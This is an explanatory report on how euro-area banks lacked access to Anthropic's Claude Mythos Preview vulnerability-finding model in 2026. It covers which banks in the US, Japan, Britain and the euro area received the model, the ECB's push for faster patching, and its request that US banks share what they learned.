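# Euro-area banks' lack of access to Claude Mythos Preview and the ECB's call for US banks to share findings

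## Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and the ECB as bank supervisor

Claude Mythos Preview is an artificial intelligence model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. That spring a few large US banks could use it to search their own systems for flaws, but euro-area banks could not. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the larger euro-area banks, told them to strengthen their defences anyway. In *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an ECB interview of 13 May, senior ECB official Frank Elderson said, "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". The same day Insurance Journal (2026) relayed a Reuters report that large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found. According to the Financial Times, Elderson also wanted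 US banks to share what they had learned. Other Europeans wanted access to the model itself, while Anthropic argued for a limited release that would give defenders a head start. The disagreement is about whether shared findings can replace access, and how much a bank's defences suffer without the model.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Suppose a bank has a website where customers view their accounts, and the site's server can pass requests to other machines inside the bank. One flaw makes the site's error messages show those machines' names. Another lets a visitor choose which internal machine the server contacts. Each flaw looks minor on its own, because knowing the names doesn't give an outsider access to the machines, and an outsider who can redirect a request still needs to know where to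 send it. An attacker who uses both flaws can reach the machine that holds the account records.

Combining small vulnerabilities into a serious attack is called chaining. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes chaining in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Linux places its core code at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting. A second flaw that lets the attacker read memory removes that protection.

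An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. In the example, it would be the exact sequence of requests that makes the bank's server return the records. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because other layers of defence blocked it. It did succeed in several attacks that start from an ordinary user's account on the machine.

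A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. A flaw that the software's developers do not know about has no patch and is called a zero-day. Publishing a patch also creates a danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Any bank that has not yet installed the patch is running software with a flaw that outsiders can now locate. Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Mythos Preview did it in under a day for less than $2,000.

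Attackers and defenders need the same skill. Both someone repairing the bank's website and someone attacking it have to find the two flaws and notice that they combine. Writing exploits also helps defenders by showing which flaws are dangerous enough to repair first. Anthropic's researchers give the example of a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. From the source code, it looked as if standard protections would block any attack, but the model's working exploit showed that those protections did not apply. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks; the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

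An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but a bank has to write a patch or wait for one, test it and install it on every affected machine. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They cite the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues also say that attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies release such models carelessly.

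### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for using it. According to the company, the model had by then found serious flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers, and thousands of such flaws overall. Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available, but hoped eventually to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Mythos Preview is the first Mythos model, and later restricted models such as Mythos 5.1 are separate systems.

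Nolan (2026), reporting the launch for Fortune, described the recipients as a group of Big Tech and cybersecurity firms. Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the non-profit Linux Foundation; and a single bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, to scan their own code and open-source code. In June, when Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, it put the April total at roughly 50 partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

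Partners were to use the model for tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities in source code, testing finished programs without seeing their source code, and simulating attacks on whole systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security.

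Most of these partners make software or equipment that other people run, which suggests that Glasswing was meant to protect those users through the partners' fixes. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the patch benefits, including a savings bank in Germany that has never used the model. But such patches don't fix flaws in code the savings bank wrote itself or mistakes in how it set up its systems, so somebody has to examine that particular bank to find them.

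Anthropic planned to share some of what the model found. It would report each flaw to the software's maintainers, after human experts had checked the most serious ones, and keep the details secret until a fix existed or 135 days had passed. Partners would exchange information "to the extent they’re able". Within 90 days Anthropic would publish what it had learned, and it intended to work with security organisations on recommendations that might include standards for regulated industries such as banking. These steps take time, and on launch day maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found, according to Carlini and colleagues.

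### Why banks are exposed

A bank's systems mix its own programs with bought software, rented cloud services and open-source components, some of them decades old. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, explains in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) what slows repairs to these systems. Designers of older systems often did not have security in mind. Vendors may be slow to produce patches, and open-source projects may lack the people to fix flaws as fast as they are found. Banks must also meet requirements on uptime, testing and change control, which keep services stable but delay repairs.

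In the earlier example, how the bank can deal with the two flaws depends on where they are. If they are in the bank's own code, its programmers can correct them. If one is in a server program that the bank bought, the bank has to wait for the vendor to fix it. If the internal machine runs a product that its maker no longer supports, a patch may never come, and the bank must replace the machine or put extra controls around it.

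Banks tend to install patches at regular intervals and test them first, because a faulty update can crash their systems. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike, now a Glasswing partner, crashed Windows computers around the world, including some at financial firms. According to the ESRB's *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a formal warning that its board adopted in June, this approach works as long as the number of flaws discovered is manageable. Researchers who found a serious flaw would usually give the vendor about 90 days to fix it before going public. If many critical patches arrive within a short time, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws unpatched and testing less, which risks an outage. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, goes further in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability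 discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, judging that AI tools already find and exploit flaws at a pace that "fundamentally breaks the traditional patch cycle".

Chaining adds to the problem because banks normally fix severe flaws first and leave minor ones for a later cycle. If an attacker can easily combine minor flaws into a major attack, ranking flaws by their individual severity is a poor way to judge how dangerous they are.

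Many banks depend on the same cloud companies and open-source components, so one vulnerability can expose all of them together, and no bank can remove this risk alone. Trouble at a single bank can also spread through the payments and trades it settles with others. Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, described a 2023 attack on the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China with ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. The bank was the largest in the world by assets and was not short of money, but the attack disrupted settlement in the market for US government debt, and staff reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet the bank's obligations.

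It is harder to say how well prepared euro-area banks are. In the same speech, Elderson ranked finance among the best-prepared sectors and noted that no cyberattack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank. In 2024 the ECB had tested how 109 banks would respond to and recover from a severe attack, examining 28 of them more closely. It found that banks had the necessary arrangements, though some could improve, and banks had since dealt with almost three-quarters of its findings. However, in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, Walker (2026) reported in November that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. These results are compatible, since a bank may be able to recover from an attack and still have weaknesses that make one easier, and a deficiency found in a review need not be serious. Still, the 92% figure suggests that most banks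 had ordinary weaknesses to fix, whether or not they could run Mythos Preview.

### What the ECB can require, and of whom

The ECB sets interest rates and, since 2014, has also supervised banks. It directly supervises the larger ones, known as significant banks, while national authorities handle the day-to-day supervision of smaller ones. There were 111 significant banks at the time of Elderson's interview with a Dutch newspaper (Ballegeer and Betlem, 2026, *Interview with Het Financieele Dagblad*). Each significant bank has a Joint Supervisory Team, which combines the results of inspections and other checks and follows up with the bank. An annual review covers the bank's capital, its liquidity (whether it can meet payments as they fall due), its business model and its governance.

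Elderson helps run the ECB as a member of its Executive Board. He is also Vice-Chair of its Supervisory Board, which makes him the second-ranking official in ECB banking supervision, after the Chair, Claudia Buch. He made his remarks about Mythos Preview as Vice-Chair.

The main law behind those remarks is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and other financial firms to identify, monitor and reduce the risks in their information technology. They must have procedures for handling and reporting serious incidents, restoring services afterwards and testing their defences. Some firms must also test their defences with a controlled attack that imitates the methods of real attackers. DORA also covers dependence on outside technology suppliers and brings critical ones, such as cloud companies, under European oversight,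 but a bank that outsources its technology remains accountable for the risks. These duties apply whether or not a bank has access to Mythos Preview.

The ECB can examine how a bank meets its legal duties, demand that it correct shortcomings and set a higher capital requirement where the bank's particular risks call for it. The ECB did not write DORA. "We are a supervisor, not a rulemaker", Elderson told Ballegeer and Betlem. The ECB's guides to good practice do not bind banks.

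In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter of 7 July to the chief executives of the significant banks, Buch (2026) asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. The plans had to cover faster patching, better detection of attacks and the reliability of suppliers, and in the longer term the replacement of old technology. The supervisory teams would then discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress. To free staff for the work, the ECB postponed one of its regular questionnaires on IT risk by five months. *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, by the law firm Linklaters, traces the request to duties that DORA already imposed. As of late May, US regulators had set no formal expectations on the subject, according to Pape (2026) in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*.

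The ECB has no comparable authority over Anthropic, which is neither a bank nor based in the EU. Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing and required new ones to meet its security standards before they could use the model. The companies that develop such models, and any export controls on the models, mostly fall under the law of other countries, and the ESRB concludes that EU institutions cannot count on early access to future models. The ECB also does not supervise the US banks that had Mythos Preview, although it does supervise the euro-area subsidiaries of several US groups. It can require the banks it supervises to patch faster, but it can only ask Anthropic for access to the model and US banks to share the model's findings.

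## Which banks had access to Mythos, and when

By mid-May 2026, five large US banks had access to Mythos Preview, but euro-area banks did not. In April, Anthropic had planned to give British and other European banks access within days or weeks, but that plan stalled. Japan's government announced on 2 June that some of its financial institutions had access, but a suspension interrupted it later that month. On 7 July, Reuters still described euro-area banks as excluded, and it is unclear whether any of them has gained access since.

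Much of this information comes from anonymous sources, because Anthropic and the banks rarely say who uses the model. "Access" is also imprecise, since a bank can have permission to use the model for weeks before it scans anything.

### United States

Anthropic named JPMorganChase as a launch partner on 7 April. Two weeks later it was still the only bank that Anthropic had publicly identified, according to *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, Reuters, 21 April). A source told Reuters that Bank of America had also belonged to Project Glasswing from the start and was testing the model internally. Bank of America was presumably one of the 40 or so additional organisations that Anthropic did not name.

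By then, other US banks had also said they had access. On 12 May, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* listed Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley alongside Bank of America, citing sources and company executives. The report did not specify when each bank received the model, or which of the four had an executive confirm access. Three weeks later, Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* again listed Goldman Sachs among the banks testing Mythos.

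Most US banks did not have access. Reuters reported that only a handful of the country's largest lenders did, and its sources said that cost and computing power were barriers for smaller ones. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best widely available model. Small US banks were therefore in much the same position as small euro-area banks, except that larger US banks were passing some of their findings to smaller ones.

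Banks with access also needed time to learn how to use the model. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team spent an entire weekend working out how to use it before looking for flaws. A bank with fewer security specialists may well have needed longer.

### The April plan for British and other European banks

Anthropic's most definite promise of access was to British financial institutions. Pip White, who runs its business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said in a television interview on 16 April that they would get the model "in the next week", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the banks seeking it, according to O'Donoghue's *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*.

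The evidence for a similar plan in the euro area is weaker. Three people told Azhar and colleagues that Anthropic would soon give European banks access. One expected this within days, and another said it might take days or weeks because Anthropic first had to check that the rollout would be secure. Their report named no European bank or euro-area country that would get access, and Anthropic did not immediately comment. According to Starling Insights, several senior bankers and regulators in Europe had told Reuters that they knew of no European financial institution with access.

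Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 29 May that British banks' access to Mythos "hasn't happened yet" (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis. He attributed the delay to the process with the US administration, but could not explain why that process differed between companies. OpenAI had meanwhile given nine major UK banks its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to CX Today.

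In July, Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry had appointed to advise on AI in banking, said that a very small number of banks in Britain had received access to Mythos and that these were mainly the UK operations of US lenders. *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers, Reuters, 14 July) also cites the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks, who had said the week before that big British lenders still had no timeline for access. Rees's account is consistent with Bailey's if Bailey meant British-owned banks, since the London arm of a US bank could get the model through its parent. A British-owned bank may also have had access, since Rees said "mainly", but the report does not name one.

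### Japan

Japan's three largest banks, known as megabanks, sought access to Mythos through Japan's finance ministry and the US Treasury. On 12 May, officials from the three banks, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui, met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), the US side signalled that it would look favourably on giving them access. The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) cited a person with direct knowledge of the matter who expected all three to gain access in about two weeks. The banks declined to comment.

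It took about three weeks. On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing, and Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the new members included the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), reporters repeatedly ask her whether the megabanks were among them. She declined to answer, saying these were contracts between private companies, but told them they could probably infer the names. She also recalled that the participants in "Glasswing" were mainly the three megabanks when she first spoke about it, although she may have been referring to Japan's own working group, which she called "Japan's version of Glasswing". The megabanks very probably did get access.

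Katayama said she understood that Anthropic had granted access, but that the start of work was "a separate matter" and preparations were continuing. Those preparations involved the banks' technology suppliers. In her view, only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, and few people believed that financial institutions had written all their own code.

### The suspension in June

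On 12 June, ten days after Katayama's announcement, Anthropic disabled access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to comply with a US export control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Japan's institutions had received the older Mythos Preview, so the directive did not obviously affect them. But at another Financial Services Agency press conference on 24 June, Katayama said that Mythos was "currently suspended" and that Bessent had told her it would return shortly. She did not say which version she meant.

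Japanese banks had probably not got far by then. Asked about the suspension on 16 June, Katayama said both that testing had started relatively early in Japan and that the country was still setting up a testing environment, according to the Financial Services Agency. If Japanese users lost access on 12 June, they had had the model for ten days at most. It is unclear whether any megabank scanned its own systems in that time, or when access resumed, if it did.

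The megabanks had alternatives to Mythos. By 24 June OpenAI was already providing them with a model, and Google had agreed to offer them CodeMender, a tool that finds vulnerabilities and writes the patches. Katayama noted that Google runs data centres in Japan, so banks would not have to send their source code abroad. She said sending code abroad had been a major concern in the financial sector. A bank allowed to use a US model may therefore still hesitate to give it source code.

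The suspension also makes the US position harder to follow. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of Mythos Preview kept their access, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. JPMorganChase joined Glasswing at the same time as Cisco and may also have kept access. In late June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore the newer model, Mythos 5, to some users, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026). It is unclear whether the five large banks were among them.

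### The euro area from May to July

Elderson's interview of 13 May confirms that euro-area banks lacked access then. Earlier that month, ECB president Christine Lagarde had said the ECB was studying defences against attacks using Mythos but was at a disadvantage without the model. Reuters added the comparison with large US banks in its report on the interview, and said Europe could fall further behind if Japan's banks got the model as expected.

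BNP Paribas, the largest bank in the euro area by assets, was among the banks without access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. According to the same article, the bank and several other European institutions were helping the French AI company Mistral develop a counterpart.

The June expansion could have changed this. The new partners came from more than 15 countries, but Anthropic declined to name them. It said they would strengthen defences in healthcare, power, water, communications and hardware. That list did not include finance, but the new partners included Japanese financial institutions, so the omission does not show that Anthropic left out European banks.

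One large euro-area financial company, the Belgian securities settlement group Euroclear, confirmed that it was getting access to Mythos, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026), a Dutch news report of 4 June. The Belgian newspaper De Tijd reported the same of SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

SWIFT is not a bank, but Euroclear is harder to classify. One of the group's companies, Euroclear Bank, holds a Belgian banking licence and so is legally a euro-area bank. However, it mainly settles trades and holds securities for other financial institutions, rather than taking deposits from households and lending to businesses. The confirmation also did not specify which company in the group would use the model. Euroclear's access is therefore weak evidence of whether ordinary banks such as BNP Paribas had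 access, although a more secure Euroclear would benefit the many banks that settle trades through it. The suspension came eight days after the report, and it is unclear whether Euroclear had started using Mythos by then.

In a 7 July report on the ECB's letter to bank chief executives, Reuters wrote that euro-area banks were "currently excluded from Mythos" (Canepa, in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*). Either Reuters did not count Euroclear as a bank, or Euroclear had lost its access in the suspension.

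The table lists the main reports by country. Each date is when the announcement or report was published, so a bank may have received access earlier.

| Country or area | Date (2026) | Reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 April | JPMorganChase is a launch partner | Anthropic |
| United States | 21 April | Bank of America has been in Glasswing from the start | Azhar and colleagues |
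| United States | 12 May | Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley also have access | Reuters |
| Japan | 13 May | Three megabanks expect access in about two weeks | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Japan | 2 June | Some unnamed financial institutions have access | Financial Services Agency |
| Japan | 24 June | Mythos is suspended but should return soon | Financial Services Agency |
| Britain | 16 April | Anthropic plans to give financial institutions access within a week | Bloomberg |
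| Britain | 29 May | British banks still lack access | Milliken |
| Britain | 14 July | A few banks, mainly UK arms of US lenders, have received access; big British lenders have no timeline | Seers |
| Euro area | 21 April | European banks may get access within days or weeks | Azhar and colleagues |
| Euro area | 13 May | Banks lack access | Reuters |
| Euro area | 4 June | Euroclear confirms that it is getting access | Nieuws.nl |
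| Euro area | 7 July | Banks remain excluded | Canepa |

### Euro-area banks since July

The exclusion may have ended soon after that last report. By 14 July Anthropic had begun offering Mythos 5 outside the United States, a spokesperson told Seers, and was working with the US government to extend access to more partners. The spokesperson did not say which countries or industries came first.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Some coverage, such as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), described this more broadly, but ENISA's access does not give banks the right to run the model on their own systems.

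As of early December, no euro-area bank is confirmed to be using Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. This is weak evidence that none does, because Anthropic would not name the organisations it added in June and banks have disclosed little. When S&P Global asked large European banks about Mythos, Deutsche Bank declined to discuss "individual suppliers or specific AI models", and Standard Chartered and UBS declined to comment. A bank that had obtained the model might have good reason to keep quiet, since attackers could infer from an announcement that it was repairing newly discovered flaws.

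It is also unclear whether the euro-area subsidiaries of US banks had access, since they may share software with parents that had Mythos Preview from the spring. In Britain, most of the few banks with access were the UK operations of US lenders. If the same was true in Frankfurt or Dublin, some banks under ECB supervision had the model, or at least benefited from its findings, while their locally owned competitors did not.

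## The ECB's position: act without access, and ask US banks to share

About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ECB supervisors were gathering information to ask banks how prepared they were. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) relayed this from Reuters, citing one anonymous source. Elderson set out the ECB's position a month later, in his 13 May interview. He argued that attackers might soon have similar tools, so banks had to strengthen their defences at once with the tools they already had.

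### The interview of 13 May

In the ECB interview, Elderson called Mythos Preview "a game-changer in cybersecurity" and said it was well ahead of existing tools in three ways. It can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, at a speed and scale not seen before. It can quickly chain seemingly minor vulnerabilities into attacks that used to take teams of experts several days. And it can work backwards from a patch to a usable attack in hours or less, where this once took weeks. The ECB did not have the model and so could not test these abilities itself, and Elderson said he was speaking from "our current understanding". Anthropic's technical account from April describes all three abilities.

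He did not know how soon others would have the same abilities, but thought the time was "likely short, maybe even very short". Other estimates from that month were more specific. According to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*, Anthropic had warned that adversaries could match the model within six to twelve months, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks thought the industry had three to five months left to prepare. Both companies sell products that customers buy when they worry about attacks, so these estimates deserve some caution.

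Elderson also expected more capable models to follow in quick succession. If he was right, a bank that obtained Mythos Preview would need access to each later model too. Anthropic released Mythos 5 the next month.

Elderson said that lack of access was no excuse, and that it made action by banks "even more critical". He didn't explain why. The likely reasoning is that a bank without the model will probably miss more of the flaws in its systems that it could have found before an attacker did, so it has to work harder at limiting the damage an attacker can do.

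He says banks should "redouble their efforts" to find their own vulnerabilities, including minor ones, using existing AI tools, because the model finds so many. They should also fix minor vulnerabilities right away instead of leaving them for later, since the model chains them together. In the earlier website example, the bank would repair both flaws now, although each looks minor on its own.

Elderson also told banks to plan for severe disruption that starts outside their own systems, since attackers could use the same tools against infrastructure that banks rely on. In a speech on 3 June, he listed cloud providers, telecommunications networks, payment systems, electricity and water.

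Elderson referred banks to the EU and national cybersecurity authorities for information about the threat. He also said that the "shifting priorities" of other banks, especially those with Mythos, "may provide valuable insights". For example, a euro-area bank might learn from seeing a US bank rush to fix a kind of flaw that it used to leave for months. Elderson did not ask US banks for anything in that interview.

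### The request to US banks

Elderson made the request in a second interview, given to the Financial Times shortly before a meeting with banks on Tuesday 26 May. The resulting article, *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*, reports that the ECB planned to urge US banks that had been using the technology to share information with European rivals that lacked it. Elderson hoped the US banks at the meeting would share lessons from testing the model.

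Both statements are the Financial Times's paraphrases. In its closest direct quote, Elderson said the ECB wanted to create an opportunity for banks "to share experiences", which could apply to any bank in the room. The paraphrases are probably accurate, since a US bank did speak at the meeting. But the exact terms of the request are unknown, and other outlets reworded it slightly. Bloomberg's *ECB convenes banks to fix flaws exposed by AI Models, FT says* (2026) reports that the ECB asked for "insights", while National Technology News' *ECB presses banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks* reports that it encouraged US lenders to share "findings".

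The Financial Times wrote of "lessons", so Elderson was probably asking for general experience rather than lists of vulnerabilities. A finding is a specific vulnerability, such as a flaw in a payment program that several banks have bought. Another bank with the same program can act on it immediately, but so can an attacker who hears of it. A lesson is more general, for example that the model often succeeds by combining flaws in old internal software. A lesson is safer to share, but the bank that receives it still has to find its own flaws.

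He called the lack of access "unfortunate", but in neither interview asked Anthropic to supply the model. The euro-area finance ministers, by contrast, had demanded access, The Next Web reported.

Elderson also told the Financial Times that an attacker could now work backwards from a patch "not in weeks but maybe in 30 minutes". Anthropic's published demonstration took much longer, though still under a day. The difference hardly matters for a bank that installs routine patches once a month, because attackers would have weeks to use the flaw either way. It matters more for a bank that can already patch within a day, which might be in time if attackers take as long as Anthropic's demonstration did, but not if they take 30 minutes. Elderson wanted banks to install patches much faster than "what is now seen as market practice", but did not give a target.

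The ECB was able to bring US banks to the meeting probably because it has authority over their euro-area subsidiaries. It directly supervises a euro-area subsidiary of each of the five large US banks known to have had Mythos Preview by mid-May. Wikipedia's *List of banks in the euro area*, which draws on the ECB's own list, includes BofA Securities Europe, Citibank Europe and Goldman Sachs Bank Europe. An ECB record of changes to its list confirms that Morgan Stanley Europe is a significant bank. The ECB has also used its authority over J.P. Morgan SE. Markets Media's *ECB Fines J.P. Morgan for Misreporting Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the ECB fined the bank €12.18 million in February 2026 for reporting wrongly calculated risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs.

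This authority would not have given the ECB the model's findings. The ECB cannot order JPMorganChase in New York to share its Mythos findings with BNP Paribas, and staff at the bank's Frankfurt subsidiary may not know them. Still, a subsidiary that deals with the ECB all year has some reason to cooperate with a voluntary request. The Next Web reported that Glasswing's rules by then allowed partners to share their findings outside the programme.

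### The meeting of 26 May

The ECB arranged the meeting in a hurry. It often holds scheduled meetings with banks, but the Financial Times described ad hoc meetings on a single issue as relatively rare. Elderson said the ECB wanted to hear the banks' assessments, stress how serious the matter was, and let the banks share experiences. In his speech the following week, he said the ECB had "brought together supervised banks" to discuss what the new models meant for them and what they should do in practice.

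Luis de Guindos, then in his last days as ECB vice-president, told reporters on 27 May that a US bank with access to Mythos had given a presentation at the meeting. Canepa, reporting for Reuters, did not name the bank or describe the presentation. The bank was presumably one of the five.

At least one US bank therefore shared something with euro-area banks within two weeks of Elderson's remark about insights. It's unclear how much it shared. A bank would hardly describe unrepaired flaws to a large group of competitors, so the presentation more likely contained lessons than findings. It's also unclear whether the ECB's request prompted the presentation or the bank had already offered it.

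De Guindos said banks of every size had to invest more in cybersecurity, and that the need for extra spending would be "quite structural". Elderson said on 3 June that strong profits gave banks an opportunity to invest. That is true at least for the sector as a whole. According to the ECB's *Feedback on the input provided by the European Parliament*, significant banks earned a return on equity of 9.5% in 2025 and paid out about 54% of their net profits in dividends and share buybacks.

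Elderson acknowledged that small and medium-sized banks may struggle to match the IT budgets of larger ones, and that some banks were still poorly prepared. He said this was "no reason for inaction" either. He hoped the ECB could help smaller banks by pointing out good practices it had seen elsewhere.

In the same speech, Elderson said that years of work on defences had raised the "price of admission" for attackers, and many had moved on to less well-prepared sectors. AI could now cut the cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, "possibly by orders of magnitude". Finance would then lose some of the protection it had gained from being a harder target. He added that the new models might work even against defences that experts had recently considered state of the art.

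He was speaking at a conference held by Goldman Sachs, one of the banks with access to Mythos Preview. He called the exchange of information on vulnerabilities, incidents and countermeasures "a cornerstone of collective resilience", but the published text of the speech contains no request to Goldman Sachs or any other US bank. He announced that the ECB would write to the chief executives of the banks it supervises.

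### Buch's letter and the banks' plans

Buch sent that letter on 7 July. She did not mention Mythos, Anthropic or the access gap. She described a long-term change in cyber threats rather than "a risk tied to any single tool", and said the new models mostly increased the speed and scale of existing risks. Her demands would therefore still apply if a bank obtained the model later.

Banks' action plans, due by 31 October, had to cover a set list of areas. Buch suggested measures for banks to consider in each area, which left them some freedom to choose others.

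She suggests that a bank start with a full inventory of its technology, including software from outside suppliers, because it cannot patch an open-source component if it doesn't know that one of its programs contains it. It should then protect the systems that face the internet, followed by cloud systems and the machines in its own buildings. It also needs enough staff to handle more frequent patches, and a procedure for approving urgent changes without disrupting its services. If a supplier runs a system, the contract should provide for equally fast repairs.

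Buch also told banks to assume that some attackers will get through the outer defences, possibly with zero-days. Banks can limit the damage by dividing their networks into sections, so that an intruder on one machine cannot easily reach the rest. They can also give each user and program only the access it needs, and keep checking who is using that access. She suggested exercises in which, for example, a zero-day compromises many systems at once or a cloud service fails.

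The letter is more cautious than Elderson's interview. In May he said that banks must fix minor vulnerabilities right away. Buch asked for "rapid, risk-based remediation while maintaining operational stability", which allows banks to fix some flaws before others and to take care that patches do not cause outages. Few banks could fix every minor flaw immediately, so Buch's request is easier to meet, but it brings back the problem that a bank may misjudge which minor flaws are dangerous in combination.

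Elderson and Buch also differed on AI tools. Elderson had told banks to look for vulnerabilities with the AI tools they had. Buch wrote that such tools could supplement ordinary scanning "where appropriate", if the bank first assessed their benefits and risks and kept them under human oversight. Elderson said in June that more than 85% of the banks under European supervision use AI, but that figure covers any use, and a bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions may never have used it to search code.

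In the letter, Buch encouraged institutions to exchange sensitive information securely, including details of vulnerabilities and how to repair them, preferably through arrangements that banks already trust. The letter makes no direct request to US banks. Since she addressed it to every significant bank, the subsidiaries of the five US banks should have received this advice too, but it did not oblige them to share anything from Mythos.

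Buch also told banks to deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections and in the 2024 test of banks' response to cyberattacks. To make room for this work, the ECB was willing to adjust inspections and some less urgent repairs case by case, in addition to postponing its IT questionnaire.

The ECB planned to compare the plans, look for common problems and share its conclusions with the significant banks, which numbered 109 on 1 September, according to the ECB. In a speech on 7 December, Buch said the ECB was reviewing the plans and would share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. It is therefore too early to tell how good the plans are or whether they have made any bank more secure. The smaller banks that national authorities supervise did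 not have to submit a plan to the ECB, but they may benefit from the good practices.

This timetable looks slow given Elderson's warning that the time left was probably short. The deadline came almost seven months after Anthropic announced the model, and after the three to five months that Palo Alto Networks had given the industry in May. In its defence, the ECB had told banks in May to act immediately, and Buch repeated this in July. Banks could start patching faster before they finished their plans. But the plans were the ECB's main way of checking that banks had acted, and it was still reading them in December.

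### The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve

On the day of Buch's letter, Canepa described the ECB's approach as more prescriptive than other major central banks'. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring people together to share what they understood about the vulnerabilities they were finding. The Bank of England had long advised British banks to strengthen their cyber defences but had not set public deadlines.

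The ECB and the Bank of England gave much the same technical advice. Buch attached a list of 13 guidelines and statements from around the world, five of them British, including a joint statement on frontier AI by the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury. The ECB had also held the kind of meeting that Bailey favoured, and it went further by requiring every significant bank to write down what it would do, by when and with what resources.

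Writing a plan takes time from the people who would otherwise be patching, but a supervisor that relies on discussion may find it harder to notice a bank that agrees with everything and then does little. The ECB supervises over a hundred banks across many countries, so comparable written plans may be more useful to it than to the Bank of England. There is no evidence yet that either method has led to faster repairs.

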